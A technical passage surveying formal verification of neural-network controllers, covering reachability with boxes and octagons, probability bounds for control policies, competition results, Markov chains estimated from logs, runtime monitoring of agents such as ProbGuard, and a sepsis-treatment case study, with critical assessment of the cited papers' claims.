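Boxes cannot represent relations between variables. Suppose one car drives exactly 10 metres behind another, and the rear car's position is between 0 and 10 metres. The smallest box containing these states gives the front car a position between 10 and 20 metres. It also contains the state in which both cars are at 10 metres, a collision that cannot happen.

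Octagons also limit the sums and differences of pairs of variables, so they can record that the distance is 10 metres. More generally, a template polyhedron limits each linear expression in a list chosen in advance, called the template. To find the successors of a region, Bacci solves an MILP for each expression to find the largest value it can take after one step from the region, given that the network chooses a certain action.

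The right template depends on the problem. For a network that controls a car's distance from the car ahead, Bacci found that boxes were too coarse because they included a distance of zero. Octagons tracked the distance but also the cars' positions on the road. Since the cars keep driving forward, every new set contained positions that the earlier sets did not, and the sets never stopped growing. A custom template that tracked the distance and the difference in speed, but not the positions, produced a proof. Discarding information that the proof didn't need helped here, as it did when the drone's distances were rounded.

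Errors also accumulate over time, because each over-approximation is the starting point for the next. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the main verification tools, describes the basic procedure, which bounds one step of the network and its environment together and repeats this to obtain a sequence of sets that contains every run up to the horizon. The method in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) can instead bound later states by linear functions of the initial state. This preserves relations across several steps that would be lost by computing a new box at every step, but it requires more computation.

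A model that records states only at each decision can miss a failure between decisions. Many controllers choose an action about every tenth of a second, while the machine keeps moving. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time and could hit a narrow obstacle between two recorded positions. Kresse and colleagues therefore enclose all the states visited between two decisions, as well as the states at the next decision. Other analyses replace the continuous motion with Euler steps, which assume that the rates of change stay constant until the next step, so the calculated next state generally differs a little from the true one. Unless the model includes a margin for this difference, it lacks a transition that the real machine can take, and the proof applies only to the Euler version of the system.

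### Proofs for unlimited time

Bacci's thesis proves A[G ¬fail] itself, for deterministic policies and for noise within known limits. It describes the method as the first for networks in control of a dynamical system over unlimited time. The networks had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 32 or 64 neurons, and each proof had a time limit of 300 seconds:

| Problem | Shape of the sets | Policies proved safe | Average time per proof |
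|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing | boxes | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Keep a ball bouncing | octagons | 11 of 11 | 47 s |
| Follow a car, exact sensors | custom template | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Follow a car, sensor errors up to 0.05 | custom template | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Balance a pole on a cart, steps of 0.001 s | custom template | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Balance a pole on a cart, steps of 0.02 s | custom template | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

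The fourth row shows that only a small fraction of the car-following policies were verified as safe when the sensors are slightly wrong. The other 17 may be unsafe, or they may be safe but too hard to verify within five minutes with this template. This result is weaker than Bacci's conclusion that only a small fraction of the policies remain safe.

In the cart problem, a failure is a pole angle of more than 12 degrees. Bacci removed the limits on the cart's position, so the template could leave the position out. The proof therefore allows the cart to roll any distance while the pole stays upright, and wouldn't be enough for a cart on a short track.

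The thesis also reports a simpler approach, which first computes from the network alone the range of inputs that leads to each action, then uses those ranges as rules for the environment. It failed for every policy, either because the sets included failure states or because time ran out.

### Bounds on a probability

Bacci and Parker's 2020 study bounds P[F≤k fail] instead. The controllers have a fault that makes them execute an action twice with probability 0.2. The abstract model is an MDP whose states are boxes. Each box is divided into pieces on which the policy takes a single action. Each step of the MDP begins with a choice of piece, followed by a random draw that determines whether the fault occurs.

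The maximum failure probability in this MDP is an upper bound on the true one. The proof is by induction on the horizon and compares a real state with a box that contains it. At horizon 0, the box counts as a failure whenever the state does. For a longer horizon, the real state's failure probability is a weighted average over the possible faults. For the piece that contains the real state, the model uses the same weights, but the values it averages, which come from the shorter horizon, are at least as large. Taking the maximum over all pieces cannot lower the result.

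The study covered two balancing problems, for networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and a horizon of seven steps:

| Problem | Variables | Abstract states | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | up to 225,000 | about 50 minutes |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | up to 75,000 | about 30 minutes |

Seven steps last 0.14 seconds at 0.02 seconds per step, the longer of the two step lengths in Bacci's thesis. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure within seven steps was 0. No path in the model from these starting states reaches a failure in that time, so the study proves a seven-step version of the invariant for them.

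Randomised policies need a different abstract model, because the probability of an action varies within a region. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses interval MDPs, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose that, within a region, the policy accelerates with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and brakes otherwise. If the probability of later failure is 0.5 after accelerating and 0.1 after braking, the worst-case probability of failure is 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.22. Model checking repeats this calculation at every step, using the probabilities within the ranges that make failure most likely.

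The ranges come from bounds on the network's outputs before the softmax. An action is most probable when its output is at its upper bound and all the others are at their lower bounds. For example, if one output lies between 1 and 2 and the only other one between 0 and 1, the first action's probability is at most e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.88, and at least e¹/(e¹ + e¹) = 0.5. The program splits regions until the ranges are narrow enough.

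The computed bounds depended heavily on the abstraction. These are the results for the bouncing ball with a horizon of 20 steps, all for the larger of two starting regions. To save time, the program could merge a new region into an earlier one that contained it:

| Shape of the regions | Merging | Bound on the failure probability | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Boxes | no | 0.006 | 91 min |
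| Octagons | yes | 0.0 | 33 min |
| Octagons | no | 0.0 | 111 min |

All four bounds are correct, but someone who saw only the first would think the controller dangerous. For the car-following problem over seven steps, the bounds ranged from 0.62 down to 0.031, and the best took two and a half hours to compute. For a pendulum over six steps, the bound was 0.057 and took about 70 minutes. These were typically the longest horizons the program could analyze within three hours.

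The bouncing-ball controller's softmax keeps every action possible, so a bound of exactly 0 means that no sequence of 20 actions can stop the ball from any of the starting states. Bacci and Parker describe the controller as fully safe over this horizon, but a policy that acted completely at random would have passed the same check.

Katz and colleagues applied similar ideas to a more realistic problem. Their networks are loosely inspired by ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots about other aircraft and tell them to climb or descend. ACAS X relies on a large table, and a network can replace such a table while using a thousandth of the storage. Each of the nine possible previous instructions has its own network, with four inputs, five hidden layers of 25 neurons and nine outputs. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet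 vertically. In the model, both aircraft accelerate at random, and the pilot responds to an instruction with a short delay and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

Where Bacci and Parker create new boxes as the search proceeds, Katz and colleagues divide the whole state space into cells and then compute a failure probability for each cell. They make two pessimistic assumptions. If the network might choose several actions in a cell, they assume the worst of them. If an action could lead from the cell to several others, they assign the probability to the most dangerous one. To reduce the resulting error, they split cells where it matters most. They tested this on a simplified version with a fixed vertical speed for the other aircraft:

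| Where the program splits cells | Cells | Running time | Bound on the collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the network's action changes | 340,000 | 3 min | 1.0 |
| Also where the possible next cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 min | 0.372 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 min | 0.0305 |
| Also where the possible actions differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 106 min | 0.0268 |

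The first bound is true of any controller, so the first three minutes of computation gave no information about this one. For the full problem, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores and produced a guarantee that the collision probability is below 0.0605 from every state in which the aircraft are 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

This bounds a probability but does not prove the invariant. Katz and colleagues explain that earlier studies had proved that collisions cannot occur, but only under strong assumptions about how the aircraft move. Under weaker assumptions, some unlikely sequence of accelerations probably leads to a collision, so the invariant would be false. They also report that, early in the project, the check exposed an error in how they had generated the policy.

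### What the tools can handle in 2026

These studies date from 2020 to 2022, and the tools have become much faster since, as two annual competitions show. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 sets of problems about networks in isolation. The task is to determine whether a network's output stays within limits for all inputs in a region, which corresponds to a step-wise check.

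The other competition concerns a network together with the system it controls. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compare four tools on 12 benchmarks with two to 12 state variables. The networks are small by current standards. One has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, another has two of 256, and many have two or three layers of 64 or fewer. The horizons range from under a second to 40 seconds. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified 14 of its 23 problem instances, disproved seven and left two undecided.

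One of the benchmarks uses vertical collision-avoidance networks much like those of Katz and colleagues. CORA solved each of its eight instances in less than a quarter of a second; three were safe and five were unsafe. But the problem is much smaller than the one that took ten days, because the other aircraft starts within a four-foot range of altitudes, the pilot follows a fixed rule for choosing the acceleration, and the horizon is ten seconds.

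A problem's difficulty depends on more than its number of variables. CORA verified a drone with 12 variables in 33 seconds, but failed on a spacecraft docking problem with only four variables and linear equations of motion, even though simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues write that "the reachable set explodes over time". The spacecraft can start anywhere in a square 36 metres wide, and its controller has two layers of 256 neurons. For a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers had cut the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the volume of the original starting set.

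The way a network is trained also affects how long the proof takes. Two networks of the same size steer a robot around an obstacle. The proof took 412 seconds for the network trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points.

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues presented CLIPPER, which splits both the regions of the state space and the ranges of individual neurons. They tested it on 12 instances from the 2025 competition, converted to Euler steps. CLIPPER handled ten of them: it verified six and computed reachable sets for four whose requirements are false. CORA, the best of the older tools, handled eight. Some of the times were:

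| Problem | Variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a car | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Control a satellite's orientation | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | inconclusive |
| Airplane (reachable set only) | 12 | 20 | 15 s | inconclusive |
| Steer a simple vehicle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Avoid an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Drone | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
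| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive |

None of the six tools in the comparison solved the last two problems. CORA succeeded with the drone in the 2026 competition, but for continuous motion, and Akinwande and colleagues caution that continuous and stepwise results are not interchangeable. CLIPPER was slower than CORA on the two vehicles that turn, probably because it returns its results as boxes. A box fits badly around a set that rotates, and the error grows with every step.

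All these results are for fixed horizons. They are stronger than a probability bound over the same period, since they exclude every failing path, but they don't establish A[G ¬fail] unless the sets also stop growing. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that highly precise methods scale poorly, and tries to reduce computation by combining a forward search from the initial states with a backward one.

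Methods that divide up the input space are still far from handling camera images. Katz and colleagues say that their method will not scale well to images, because each added input multiplies the number of cells, just as each added variable multiplies the number of states in a finite model. With ten divisions per input, even a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels gives 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

Designers can also choose a controller that is easier to verify. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. The verifier then looks up the action instead of bounding a network's output, and over-approximates only the successor states. They cite evidence that such controllers often perform about as well as ordinary networks on standard control tasks. Their repair procedure, ReachECO, relies on the same structure.

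## Models estimated from recorded behaviour

The models so far came from people who knew the system well enough to write down its transitions. Nobody can do this reliably for a patient in intensive care, the traffic around a car or a household robot controlled by a language model. But researchers often have a log, a step-by-step record of the states the system visited while some controller was running. They estimate a Markov chain from the log and then check the chain like any other model.

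### Counting and dividing

Two moments in a log rarely agree in every measured detail, so the first step is to group similar states. The groups may come from a clustering algorithm or from a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on. The next step is to count. If the log leaves group s a total of n(s) times, and n(s, t) of these steps lead to group t, the estimated probability is:

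```
Tr(s)(t)  =  n(s, t) / n(s)
```

Estimating a model from recorded behaviour works well for common events. *SafetyDrift* (2026) estimates a Markov chain for AI agents that use software tools. It assigns each step of 285 recorded runs to one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", and counts 2,375 transitions between them. An agent at the level "mild" has a 13% probability of moving directly to "violated" at the next step. If 500 of the transitions started at "mild", the standard error of this estimate would be about 1.5 percentage points, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

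An estimated chain can also contain a path to failure that no recorded run followed. Suppose one run goes from state A through B to a safe end, and another starts in C, passes through B and fails. The chain then has a path from A through B to failure. If B is a single state that includes everything relevant to the future, the real system can follow this path too. But if B is a group of states, the two runs may have passed through different members of it, and the real system may be unable to follow the path.

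### Transitions that the log misses

Suppose a team has no model of the water tank and records the faulty policy until the log contains 10,000 steps out of L. On each of these steps, the water jumps to H with a probability of one in a million. The log therefore misses the jump with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99. In that case the water only alternates between L and M, and the estimated chain is:

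```
L  --->  M    10,000 / 10,000 = 1
M  --->  L    10,000 / 10,000 = 1
```

A search of the chain estimated from the log visits two states and finds that A[G ¬fail] is true, although an overflow is certain to occur eventually under the policy. The estimated probabilities are all within one millionth of the true ones, but whether an invariant holds depends on which probabilities are exactly 0, and estimating by counting assigns 0 to every transition that is missing from the log.

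More data would help only slowly, because the team would need about three million steps out of L for a 95% chance of recording the jump. If they did record it, the next step in the log would be the overflow, since the faulty policy fills at H. They could then learn that the policy is unsafe by reading the log, without estimating a chain.

A common remedy for missing transitions is Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant α to the count of every transition that somebody considers possible. If k(s) is the number of possible successors of s, the estimate becomes:

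```
Tr(s)(t)  =  (n(s, t) + α) / (n(s) + k(s) · α)
```

Depending on the controller's action, the tank can physically go from L to M or H, from M to L, H or F, and from H to M or F. With α = 1, the step from M to F gets a probability of 1/10,003. The smoothed chain has a path to overflow, so the faulty policy now fails the check.

Unfortunately the repaired policy fails too. It differs from the faulty one only at H, which neither log is likely to contain, so the two logs look the same and lead to the same chain:

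| Chain | A[G ¬fail], faulty policy | A[G ¬fail], repaired policy | P[F≤100 fail] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated by counting | true | true | 0 for both |
| Estimated with smoothing, α = 1 | false | false | about 0.01 for both |
| True induced chain | false | true | 0.00005 and 0 |

The smoothed estimate of 0.01 is about 200 times too high for the faulty policy, and it mostly reflects the choice of α. With α = ½ it would be half as large.

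Any method that uses only the log must give both policies the same verdict, because their logs are identical. To tell the policies apart, the team needs other information, such as a list of the transitions possible under each policy. With that list, smoothing would give the right verdict on both policies, but so would searching the list alone, so the counts wouldn't be needed to check the invariant.

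### Checking a summary of a policy

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) checks neural networks using recorded runs. In two of its tasks, Navigation2 and Maze, a simulated agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. In the third, a policy chooses insulin doses for a simulated diabetic. A clustering method sorts the recorded states into groups that a person can understand, such as "near the start". The paper estimates the probabilities of moving between groups by counting the moves in the recorded runs, then uses Storm to check the resulting graph.

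Le and colleagues check P≥p[¬unsafe U goal], the reach-avoid property from an earlier section, which is weaker than the invariant. They train a second network, the risk critic, to estimate the total safety cost that the policy will incur from a given state onwards, with later costs counting for less. They label a group "unsafe" if this estimate is above a threshold, whether or not a collision has happened. Errors in the critic's estimate can therefore put the label on a group in which no collisions happen, or leave it off one in which they do.

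Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each task. Le and colleagues also searched for violations by simulation. Their search runs the policy from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk, and alters states along the way to push the run into regions that the recorded data cover poorly. With a limit of 100 simulated runs, it found 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2.

The search deliberately starts in risky states, so these figures do not mean that the policy fails in 94% of ordinary runs. The search also counts a violation as soon as the critic's estimate exceeds a threshold, whether or not a collision follows. Some of the altered states may be unreachable from the normal start, which would make them irrelevant to an invariant. Still, a gap this large suggests that the graph leaves out much of what the policy can do.

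The result of the check also depends on how the states are grouped. As an alternative, Le and colleagues tried k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each state to the nearest of k centres. They also measured in what share of the groups the graph has the same action as the policy:

| Task | Violations, readable groups | Violations, k-means | Matching actions, readable groups | Matching actions, k-means |
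|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation2 | 5 to 11 | 2 | 83% | 60% |
| Maze | 5 to 11 | 0 | 51% | 36% |
| Insulin dosing | 5 to 11 | 0 | 37% | 25% |

With k-means, two of the three policies would have passed. Finding more violations with the readable groups doesn't by itself show that those groups are better, since a poor grouping can also create false violations. Their closer match to the policy's actions does suggest that they describe the policy more faithfully. Even so, the graph for insulin dosing has the wrong action in nearly two thirds of the groups, so there is little reason to trust either verdict on that policy.

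A shield is a program that replaces risky actions while the agent is running. The most worrying result is that Storm found no violations in the shielded policies for Maze and Navigation2, but the guided search found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. Le and colleagues conclude that shielding can help a policy wrongly pass the check. One likely reason is that the shield intervenes where the critic's estimate is high and the label "unsafe" comes from the same critic, so Storm is partly checking the shield against the critic that controls it.

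### Two claims about the summary

Le and colleagues write that if Storm finds a violation, they conclude "with certainty that the policy is unsafe". This doesn't follow, because grouping states can create spurious paths. Suppose the tank's log includes a maintenance test with a stuck valve, in which the tank goes from H′ to F. The log also includes a rare ordinary run in which the repaired policy takes the tank from L to H and back to M. If the team groups states by water level, H and H′ merge, and the model contains the false alarm from the previous section, L, {H, H′}, F, even though each step was recorded.

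Mistakes by the critic and sampling error can also cause false violations. If the requirement is a probability of at least 0.95 and the true value is 0.96, an estimate from a small log could easily be 0.94. A reported violation is certain only if someone runs the actual policy from a real starting state and it fails.

The other claim is a theorem that if the policy has an unsafe run, the combination of Storm and guided search misses it with probability at most δ. It assumes, among other things, that the graph over-approximates the states the policy can reach, so that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a group with a high estimated risk. If the graph were an over-approximation, a safe verdict would carry over to the policy by the preservation theorem of the previous section. But the paper adds the search because the limited data "may omit critical transitions". A graph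 built from counts can both lack rare transitions and contain spurious paths, so it is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation, and neither a safe nor an unsafe verdict carries over to the policy.

The proof also fails to establish that the search will find unsafe runs outside the graph. It assumes that a measure of uncertainty is high in unfamiliar regions and concludes that the search will include them, but the search has a limited budget and may not reach them all. The theorem sets no minimum number of runs, so it would give the same δ for a budget of one run. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, and they show that the search finds many problems that the model checker misses.

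### Predicting failures at run time

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses an estimated chain more modestly, to monitor an agent while it works and intervene when the chain predicts unsafe behaviour. The paper states the requirement as AG ¬unsafe, but the program computes `P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]` from the agent's current state. Wang and colleagues point out that only the path formula has a probability.

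The program intervenes if the computed probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. In one example, θ is 0.9 and the computed probability is 0.86 for a household agent about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, so the program adds a warning to the text that the agent's language model receives.

Estimated chains are better suited to computing a probability than to checking an invariant, because a slightly wrong probability can still be useful. ProbGuard smooths its counts with α = 1, which gives a positive probability to every transition on a hand-written list of valid ones. The list excludes, for example, a step from a collision to the destination. If the valid transitions lead from the agent's current state to an unsafe one, the invariant is false on the smoothed chain because of the list, whatever the agent did in the log.

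Some driving rules have deadlines, such as the rule that a car must start moving within 10 seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. Wang and colleagues handle these rules with a monitor variable like the one in the first section. It counts down from 100 to 0, one step every tenth of a second, and can also be "idle" or "violated", which makes 103 possible values. A missed deadline then becomes a failure state.

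### How small errors grow

An estimated chain may have accurate single-step probabilities and still give a badly wrong probability of failure. Suppose a car waits at a junction. At each step it stays there with probability 0.99998, crosses safely with probability 10⁻⁵ and collides with probability 10⁻⁵. The probability of an eventual collision is ½. If the estimate from the log is 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the collision step, the computed probability rises to ¾, so an error of 0.00002 in one step produces an error of 0.25 in the result.

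Wang and colleagues use an existing bound that takes this effect into account. It multiplies the single-step error by a conditioning number, which measures how strongly the chain can amplify errors, and the number of observations needed grows with the square of that number. They ask for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence:

| Domain | Conditioning number | Runs needed | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|
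| Household tasks, with smoothing | 1 to 481 | 530 to 100,000 | 30 per task |
| Driving, with smoothing | 10⁷ to 10⁸ | impractically many | none |
| Driving, without smoothing | not needed | 185 to 1,016 | 30 per scenario |

Driving is difficult to model because the car, like the one at the junction, stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore use plain counts there instead of smoothing, with a weaker guarantee that covers only the property they monitor. But plain counts give probability 0 to any transition missing from the log, and some transitions in these chains have probabilities below 10⁻⁵ per control cycle. At ten cycles per second, such a transition occurs on average less than once in 2.8 hours of driving.

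They acknowledge that 30 runs are too few for either guarantee, and say they wanted to find out whether the warnings are useful with realistic amounts of data. For comparison, the Okamoto bound from an earlier section gives a margin of about ±0.25 for a probability estimated directly from 30 independent runs. Even with enough data, a margin of 0.1 could not distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails in one run out of ten.

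A guarantee of this kind also covers only sampling error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover a bad grouping of states, and their kitchen example shows how that can happen. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least the permitted time. An agent that left one minute ago is therefore in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, and the chain predicts the same risk for both, however large the log. Recording the minutes would fix the problem but spread the same data over more states. Marzari and colleagues make the general point that interpreting a guarantee requires knowing what the abstraction preserves and what it leaves out.

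### How useful the warnings are

For driving, Wang and colleagues tested seven simulated scenarios that end in a violation, using the driving software Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation. They also ran it on safe recordings to count false alarms. These are the results for three of the scenarios:

| Threshold θ | Collision during a left turn | Another collision | Failure to stop at a red light | False alarms |
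|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 s before | 12.57 s before | 0.01 s before | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.76 s before | 23.02 s before | 0.01 s before | 75% |
| 0.7 | 23.87 s before | 38.66 s before | 15.15 s before | 100% |

The longest warning, nearly 39 seconds, comes from a threshold at which the alarm also went off in every safe scenario, so the alarm gives no information. At the threshold without false alarms, the warning times in the seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. The longer warnings would give the car time to brake, but the shortest is useless.

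For household tasks, the agent was a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, in a simulated home. When the predicted probability of staying safe fell below θ, ProbGuard either halted the agent or gave it a warning and let it continue. The last two columns show how far each rate fell compared with the agent on its own:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Fall in unsafe runs | Fall in completed tasks |
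|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | | |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

Halting at θ = 0.9 prevents 94% of the unsafe runs but also 82% of the successful ones. This is only a little better than halting runs at random, which would reduce both by the same percentage. The chain's predictions are better than chance but too coarse to justify halting.

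Warnings work much better, because the agent can change its plan and still finish the task. It isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the chain, because a reminder about the stove might help even at a random moment, and the comparison doesn't include such reminders. One run in seven still ends badly, so warnings reduce risk but are not a substitute for the invariant.

### An exact policy in an estimated hospital

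Le and colleagues, like ProbGuard, estimate the behaviour of the policy and its surroundings together, from the same counts. If the developer retrains the policy, the old log no longer describes it. An alternative is to estimate only how the surroundings respond to each action, and to run the network to find which action it takes.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, verifies treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built the patient model from the hospital records of about 17,000 people. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and used k-means to sort the blocks into about 700 groups, based on 47 features such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values. The 25 actions combine five dose levels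 of intravenous fluids with five dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. For each group and action, they counted how often patients moved to each possible next state.

Gross trained a network with four layers of 512 neurons and built its induced chain with COOL-MC. The invariant "no patient ever dies" is false for every policy in the model, so Gross computed the probabilities of survival and death. Under the trained policy, a patient survives with probability 0.8751 and dies with probability 0.1249. Storm also computed the highest and lowest survival probabilities achievable by any policy, which are 0.8751 and 0.633. The paper calls the trained policy's values "exact" and the highest and lowest probabilities "hard bounds".

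Both descriptions are correct for the model but misleading for patients, because the numbers depend heavily on how the researchers processed the records. Choudhary and colleagues disregarded a treatment in a group of patients if the records contained 20 or fewer examples of it. When they lowered this threshold to 5, the highest survival rate achievable in the model rose from 0.88 to 0.96. The survival rate in the records was 0.77.

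They suspect, plausibly, that the best policy in the second model exploits rare treatments that happened to turn out well. A treatment that helps in three cases out of four has a 0.18 probability of succeeding in all of six recorded uses. Among hundreds of rarely used treatments, many will therefore look perfect, and an algorithm that maximises survival will choose them. The "hard bound" moves by eight percentage points when a data-cleaning rule changes, so it isn't a limit on what medicine can achieve.

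The lower limit of 0.633 is even less informative. If a policy chooses a treatment that the researchers disregarded, the model replaces it with a random choice among the remaining ones. The researchers did this so that standard learning algorithms could use the model. It is a sensible choice for comparing algorithms, but it hides danger in a safety check. In a group where only one treatment has enough examples, all 25 actions have the same effect in the model, so a policy could choose an extreme dose there without changing its computed survival probability. A policy that chooses treatments at random has the same survival rate in this model as the doctors, 0.78.

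Missing transitions are a problem here too. A treatment with 21 recorded uses counts as well documented, but a complication that occurs in 5% of cases has a 0.34 probability of never appearing in those 21 uses. A claim that something never happens under the trained policy would therefore be much less well supported than the survival probability, which averages over many patients.

Even the policy is represented exactly only for about 700 average patients, because COOL-MC gives the network the average values of each group. A real patient has different values, for which the network might choose a different dose. As with the aircraft controllers in the previous section, checking sample points does not guarantee how the network behaves on the inputs between them.

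The study's most useful finding depends less on the estimated probabilities. Gross tested which inputs the network relies on and found that, in 93.4% of states, the most important one was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The policy may therefore have learned to continue the previous treatment instead of responding to the patient's condition. The policy's survival probability, which equals the best possible value in the model, does not reveal this problem. Both papers warn against using the model to guide medical practice.

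### How many observations are enough

Without further knowledge, no finite log can establish an invariant, because a transition can always be too rare to appear in the log. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves a similar result for "eventually". If one can only sample a finite MDP, one cannot learn a proof that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability 1, or even confirm a proposed proof, and allowing a small chance of error does not change this. The only obstacle is transitions with extremely small probabilities, and one standard assumption removes it.

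Researchers in this field usually assume a known lower limit p_min on the probability of every possible transition. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) presents a method that needs only this limit, whereas earlier methods also required the number of states, the complete graph of transitions or other information about the chain. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger extended the approach to MDPs in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019). Their algorithm needs either p_min or the graph, and often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. They report that earlier methods could take longer than the age of the universe on models with a handful of states.

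With p_min, a log can support an invariant. If a possible transition has probability at least p_min, then n steps out of its starting state miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−n · p_min). A state has at most 1/p_min successors, since their probabilities add up to 1. In a chain with N states, the probability that any transition is missing is therefore at most (N / p_min) · e^(−n · p_min). For this to be at most δ, the log needs the following number of steps out of each state:

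```
n  =  ln( N / (p_min · δ) ) / p_min
```

If no transition is missing, a search of the recorded transitions gives the right verdict. For the repaired tank policy, with three reachable states, p_min = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, n is about 18 million. But the water reaches H only once in about two million steps, so at one step per minute, recording 18 million steps that start in H would take about 70 million years unless the team can set the water level by hand.

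The confidence level is valid only if p_min is right. If the team assumed that no transition is rarer than one in a thousand, about 11,000 steps out of each state would seem to be enough. With probability 0.99, the log of the faulty policy would then contain no double fill, and the team would declare that policy safe with "95% confidence". They could not detect the mistake from the log, because the transition that contradicts their assumption would be missing from it.

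*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) reports the view that knowing p_min is a relatively light and realistic assumption in many settings, especially compared with knowing the whole graph. That is reasonable for a randomised program, whose author can look up the smallest probability in the code. But nobody knows p_min for a valve that sticks once in a million operations. For a drone in normally distributed wind, there is no positive lower bound, since the probability of a gust near a particular strength can be arbitrarily small.

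*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) treats guaranteeing perfect safety in an unknown environment as impractical and aims instead for a chosen probability of safety over a fixed number of steps. Such a bound does not require p_min or, in its simplest form, a Markov chain. By the rule of three, 30 clean runs limit the probability of failure to about 10% per run, and 3,000 limit it to about 0.1%. The runs need only be independent and representative of how the controller will be used. An estimated chain may make better use of scarce data, but only if its states are grouped well, which is harder to confirm than the bound itself.

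Statistics can therefore replace knowledge of how probable each transition is, but not knowledge of which transitions are possible. If the tank's maker knows from the valve's design that a double fill can happen, the team can include the step from L to H even if the log contains no double fill. A search then gives the correct verdict on both policies, and the team needs the log only to estimate how often the faulty policy would overflow the tank.

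## What to do when the check fails

When A[G ¬fail] is false, the search returns a path that ends in a failure state. The path may reveal a mistake in the controller, or it may exist only in the model. The developer can proceed as follows:

1. Replay the path on the real controller and a simulator.
2. If the system cannot follow the path, split the abstract states that caused the false alarm and check again.
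3. If the system can follow it, change the controller and check again.

Both branches need a complete new check. A finer model may contain another path to failure, and a changed controller may fail somewhere else.

### Replaying the path

At each step of the path, the developer puts the simulator into the current state and checks whether the controller really chooses the action on the path and whether the system can then move to the next state. The developer has to force the random events. For the faulty tank policy, the path is L, H, F. Without forcing, the simulator would need about a million fills to produce the first step, so the developer makes the first fill a double one. The controller then fills at H and the tank overflows. The failure is real, so the developer changes the action at H to "drain". The repaired policy passes the new check.

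Ordinary simulated runs can't replace this procedure, because if they don't reproduce the failure, the path may be spurious or it may contain a rare event.

The other branch begins with the repaired policy and the abstract model that merges H with H′, the state with the stuck valve. The check returns L, {H, H′}, F. Because an abstract state stands for many real ones, the replay has to follow all of them. If the path is B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ, it computes these sets:

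```
R₀    =  the real initial states in B₀
Rᵢ₊₁  =  the successors of states in Rᵢ that lie in Bᵢ₊₁
```

The path is real exactly when Rₙ contains a failure state. In the tank, R₀ is {L}, R₁ is {H} and R₂ is empty, because the controller drains at H and the water returns to M. The replay stops in the merged state, so that is the state to split. It contains H, which the run reaches, and H′, which the run does not reach. Of the two, only H′ leads to F. After the split, no arrow from L, M or H leads to H′ or F, so the invariant is true.

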